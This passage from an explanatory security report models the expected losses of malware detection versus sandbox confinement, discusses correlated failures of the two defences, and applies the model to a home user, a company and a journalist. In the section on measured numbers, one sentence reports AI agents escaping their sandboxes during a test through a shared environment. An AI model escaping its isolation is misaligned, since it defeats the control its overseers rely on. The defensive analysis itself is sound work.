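The numbers in this table are illustrative, with L = 100, B = 10 and p = 0.2.

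| Defence | Expected loss if q = 0.02 | Expected loss if q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection alone | 20 | 20 |
| Confinement alone | 11.8 | 37 |
| Both | 2.36 | 7.4 |

Confinement alone is better than detection alone when

p > q + (1 − q)B/L

At q = 0.02 the right-hand side is 0.118, so a detector that misses 20% of attacks has a higher expected loss than the sandbox. At q = 0.3 the right-hand side is 0.37, and the same detector has the lower expected loss. A detector whose miss rate is below B/L has a lower expected loss than even a perfect sandbox (q = 0).

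The model can also help in deciding what to improve. When q is 0.02, most of the expected loss comes from what the editor can do inside the sandbox, so halving B would save 4.9, while halving q would save only 0.9. When q is 0.3, halving q would save far more than halving B.

A q of 0.02 might be realistic for an up-to-date phone, though that is a guess. Flatpak in 2020 had a higher q than the right-hand column, since about 42% of its programs had permissions that let them escape the sandbox. With q at 0.42, the expected loss under confinement alone would be about 48.

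The formulas leave out the costs the defences create. In the earlier example of a million files, the scanner raised about ten false alarms for every malicious file. If each false alarm cost 1 to sort out, detection's expected loss would rise from 20 to 30 per attack. A sandbox that kept breaking legitimate programs would also add a cost. *Beyond the Hype* (2020) used a fuller model that includes the cost of handling harmless files as well as the cost of attacks. Under its assumptions, a signature scanner on each computer was the best single tool.

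*Beyond the Hype* also assumes that malware which is harder to detect does more damage when it gets through. Multiplying the average loss by the average miss rate then understates the expected loss. Suppose 90% of attacks are common ones that get past the detector 1% of the time and cause a loss of 10 when they do, while the other 10% get past it half the time and cause a loss of 910. The loss would average 100 if every attack got through, and the average miss rate is 5.9%, so multiplying the two gives 5.9. The true expected loss is about 46, because most of the attacks the detector misses are the more damaging kind.

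### Fifty attempts instead of one

A model can rewrite malware with little effort, so an attacker can send many variants. If each has an independent 5% chance of getting past the detector, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

That figure matters most when the attacker needs only one success, for example when 50 employees each receive a different variant and any one of them could let the attacker into the company's network. If the variants go to 50 unrelated households, the expected number of victims is 2.5 whether or not the attempts are independent.

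Real attempts are often far from independent. Lohn (2025) points out in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that when worms or botnets attack a target many times, the attempts usually all fail or all succeed because they use the same technique. He expects that AI could make the attempts more varied.

A rule that catches a whole family, like the short sequences shared by all the Lua variants, would remove most of the attacker's advantage. If there is a 90% chance that the vendor already has such a rule, the attacker gets 50 separate chances only in the remaining 10% of cases, and the overall chance of success falls from 92% to about 9%. If the vendor must see ten variants before it can write the rule, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them has already got through.

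Rewriting the malware gives the editor no extra chances to get around the sandbox's rules. With q = 0.02 for the whole campaign, the chance that a variant evades the detector and escapes the sandbox is about 1.8%.

An attacker who learns from failures is more dangerous. In one of Lohn's examples, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences. Each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a defence, which then stays broken, and a 5% chance of exposing the attacker. The chance that anyone gets through all 15 unnoticed is just under 5%. Doubling the number of defences cuts that chance to about two in 100 million, while doubling the number of attackers raises it to only about 9%.

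This result is encouraging, but it depends on having 15 separate defences. With only two, the same formula gives a single attacker a 14% chance of getting through unnoticed. The formula also assumes that each failed attempt might expose the attacker, but the Russian espionage group whose agents tested malware against security products could fail as often as it liked before approaching a victim.

### When both defences fail together

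Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give a correction for defences that don't fail independently:

chance that both fail = pq + covariance

The covariance is positive when the attacks that get past one defence also tend to get past the other. Littlewood and Strigini apply the formula to pairs of intrusion detectors, but it holds for any two defences. They call claims of independence "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct".

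Suppose one attack in ten comes from a skilled attacker, who gets past the detector 92% of the time and out of the sandbox 20% of the time. The other attackers get past the detector 12% of the time and never escape the sandbox. On average, p and q are still 0.2 and 0.02, but both defences fail in 1.84% of attacks instead of 0.4%. The expected loss with both defences rises from 2.36 to 3.66, which is still well below the loss with either alone.

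An escape into the kernel links the failures of confinement and detection more strongly, because an attacker who controls the kernel can switch off the detector. The next table assumes that whenever confinement fails, the attacker switches off the detector before it can react, and that the same attacker could use the same flaw on a computer with no sandbox.

| Defence | Expected loss if q = 0.02 | Expected loss if q = 0.3 |
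|---|---|---|
| Detection alone | 21.6 | 44 |
| Confinement alone | 11.8 | 37 |
| Both | 3.96 | 31.4 |

Confinement alone is now better in both columns. An attacker with a kernel exploit defeats either defence, so the comparison depends only on the other attackers, and confinement is better whenever p is greater than B/L. But many failures of confinement don't involve the kernel. A Flatpak program that escapes because it can write to the home folder has only the user's permissions, so the detector keeps running. Most devices fall somewhere between the two tables.

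Criminals already routinely switch off detectors. ESET's *EDR killers explained* describes almost 90 tools in use that disable security products, usually just before ransomware starts encrypting files. Of these, 54 exploit flawed kernel drivers. One gang, Warlock, has tried dozens of such tools in a single break-in. ESET strongly suspects that AI helped write some of them. ESET doesn't report how often the tools work, and the attackers generally had high privileges before using them, so the count is little evidence about sandbox escapes. The tools do show that several checks inside one product can fail at once.

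Separate products can fail together too. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) tested the signature engines of antivirus products on 1,599 malware samples from 2008. Adding a second engine helped a lot, since none of the 26 best engines caught every sample each day, but 80 of the 325 possible pairs did. Yet at least one sample got past 14 engines on the same day, which would be almost impossible if they failed independently. Shared engines are one reason, and *ClarAVy* (2025) adds that some vendors copy each other's results.

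AI could create new ways for detection and confinement to fail together if similar models write the detector's rules, set the permissions and test the result. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that would have been possible if their failures had been independent.

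Sandboxes on different machines also fail together, because one escape flaw works on every unpatched machine. If 1,000 identical computers each have a q of 0.02, the result may be closer to a 2% chance of 1,000 escapes than to 20 escapes. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) found that even deliberately varied software takes less effort to attack than a model with independent flaws predicts. q also varies with the software version. For the Coruna exploit kit, it was high on an old version of iOS and close to zero on a current one, so an average would be inaccurate for both.

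### Which of the numbers anyone has measured

Laboratories have measured p fairly well for common malware. In the spring test by AV-Comparatives, the weakest business product missed only nine of the 200 web attacks. In AV-TEST's *The best security solutions for Windows 11*, eight of 14 home products caught everything, and the weakest scored 91.7% on part of the test.

There is much less evidence about targeted attacks. AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* (2025) ran 15 against each of six business products. Three products stopped all 15, two missed two each, and one missed six, for an overall miss rate of about 11% (10 of 90). With only 15 attacks per product, one with a true miss rate of 18% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score. The vendors also chose to take part, so their products may not be typical.

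Detection rates measured in a laboratory may not hold on people's own computers. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024), a research detector trained in an analysis sandbox caught only 15% of malware on real computers when the recording of a program's behaviour contained fewer than ten actions. About a fifth of the recordings from those computers were that short.

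Nobody seems to have measured q for any widely used sandbox. Calculating it from counts of flaws and infections would also require the number of attacks that confinement stopped. *pokiSEC* (2025), which describes an analysis sandbox, uses the number of components exposed to the malware to calculate an upper limit on the chance of escape, but somebody still has to supply the rate at which those components have flaws. Isolation may also fail somewhere unexpected. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) reports that when AI agents escaped during a test in July 2026, isolation failed first between sandboxes, through an environment they shared.

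B and L are also mostly guesses. They depend on what a person keeps on the device, and no study in this field has compared losses from the same malware with and without confinement.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that rough probabilities are still useful, because one design can be better than another across a wide range of values. The three cases below use rough probabilities for this kind of comparison.

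### A home user, a company and a journalist

*Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) distinguishes organisations that face many unskilled attackers from those that face a few skilled ones, and warns that the same defences may not suit both. L is 100 throughout the table. Only the 0.002 and the 0.11 come from tests. The 0.90 follows from the 0.11 if the company faces 20 independent attempts, and the rest are guesses.

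| Case | p | q | B | Detection alone | Confinement alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home user, common malware | 0.002 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 | 11.8 | 0.02 |
| Home user, brand-new malware | 0.3 | 0.02 | 10 | 30 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| Company, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.1 | 60 | 11 | 64 | 7 |
| Company, 20 attempts | 0.90 | 0.1 | 60 | 90 | 64 | 58 |
| Journalist facing a state | 0.9 | 0.3 | 10 | 90 | 37 | 33 |

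For a home user, few defences do better than detection against malware that vendors have had weeks to study. On these numbers, confinement alone does better only if brand-new malware makes up more than about 39% of attacks. AI may be raising that share, but nobody has measured it. Updates also help. In AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026), many malicious websites failed because the test computer was up to date. A phone gives a home user both defences without extra work, so there is little reason to choose between them.

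The company's B is high because its programs need access to valuable data. If the intruder logs in with a stolen password, confining apps does nothing and B equals L. Detection looks good against one attempt but poor against an intruder who can keep trying unnoticed, so its value depends largely on whether anyone responds to the alarms. In Lohn's 2019 model, if defences only slow an intruder down, the company needs more of them than the time to discover the intruder divided by the time to break each defence. If discovery takes 20 hours and each barrier takes five to break, the company needs more than four barriers. If an AI agent breaks each barrier in one hour, the company needs more than 20, or much faster discovery.

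The journalist's numbers are the least certain. In *APT Detection Coverage Test 2026* (reposted by harlan4096, 2026), AV-Comparatives lists investigative journalists among the possible targets of long-running attacks, but it tested whether products recognise well-known tools. A state can write a new tool and test it against the same products before using it. Littlewood and Strigini think we can learn almost nothing from statistics about one-off attacks by hostile governments.

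The ranking is nonetheless fairly robust. If the detector misses 90% of such attacks, confinement alone is better for any q below about 0.89. Adding detection to confinement reduces the expected loss only slightly, and that estimate assumes that an attacker who escapes leaves the detector running. If installing updates promptly and using Lockdown Mode cut q from 0.3 to 0.1, the loss with confinement alone would fall from 37 to 19. The journalist can also reduce the loss by keeping less on the phone. Halving what an attacker could steal, both inside and outside the sandbox, would halve the expected loss for any p and q.
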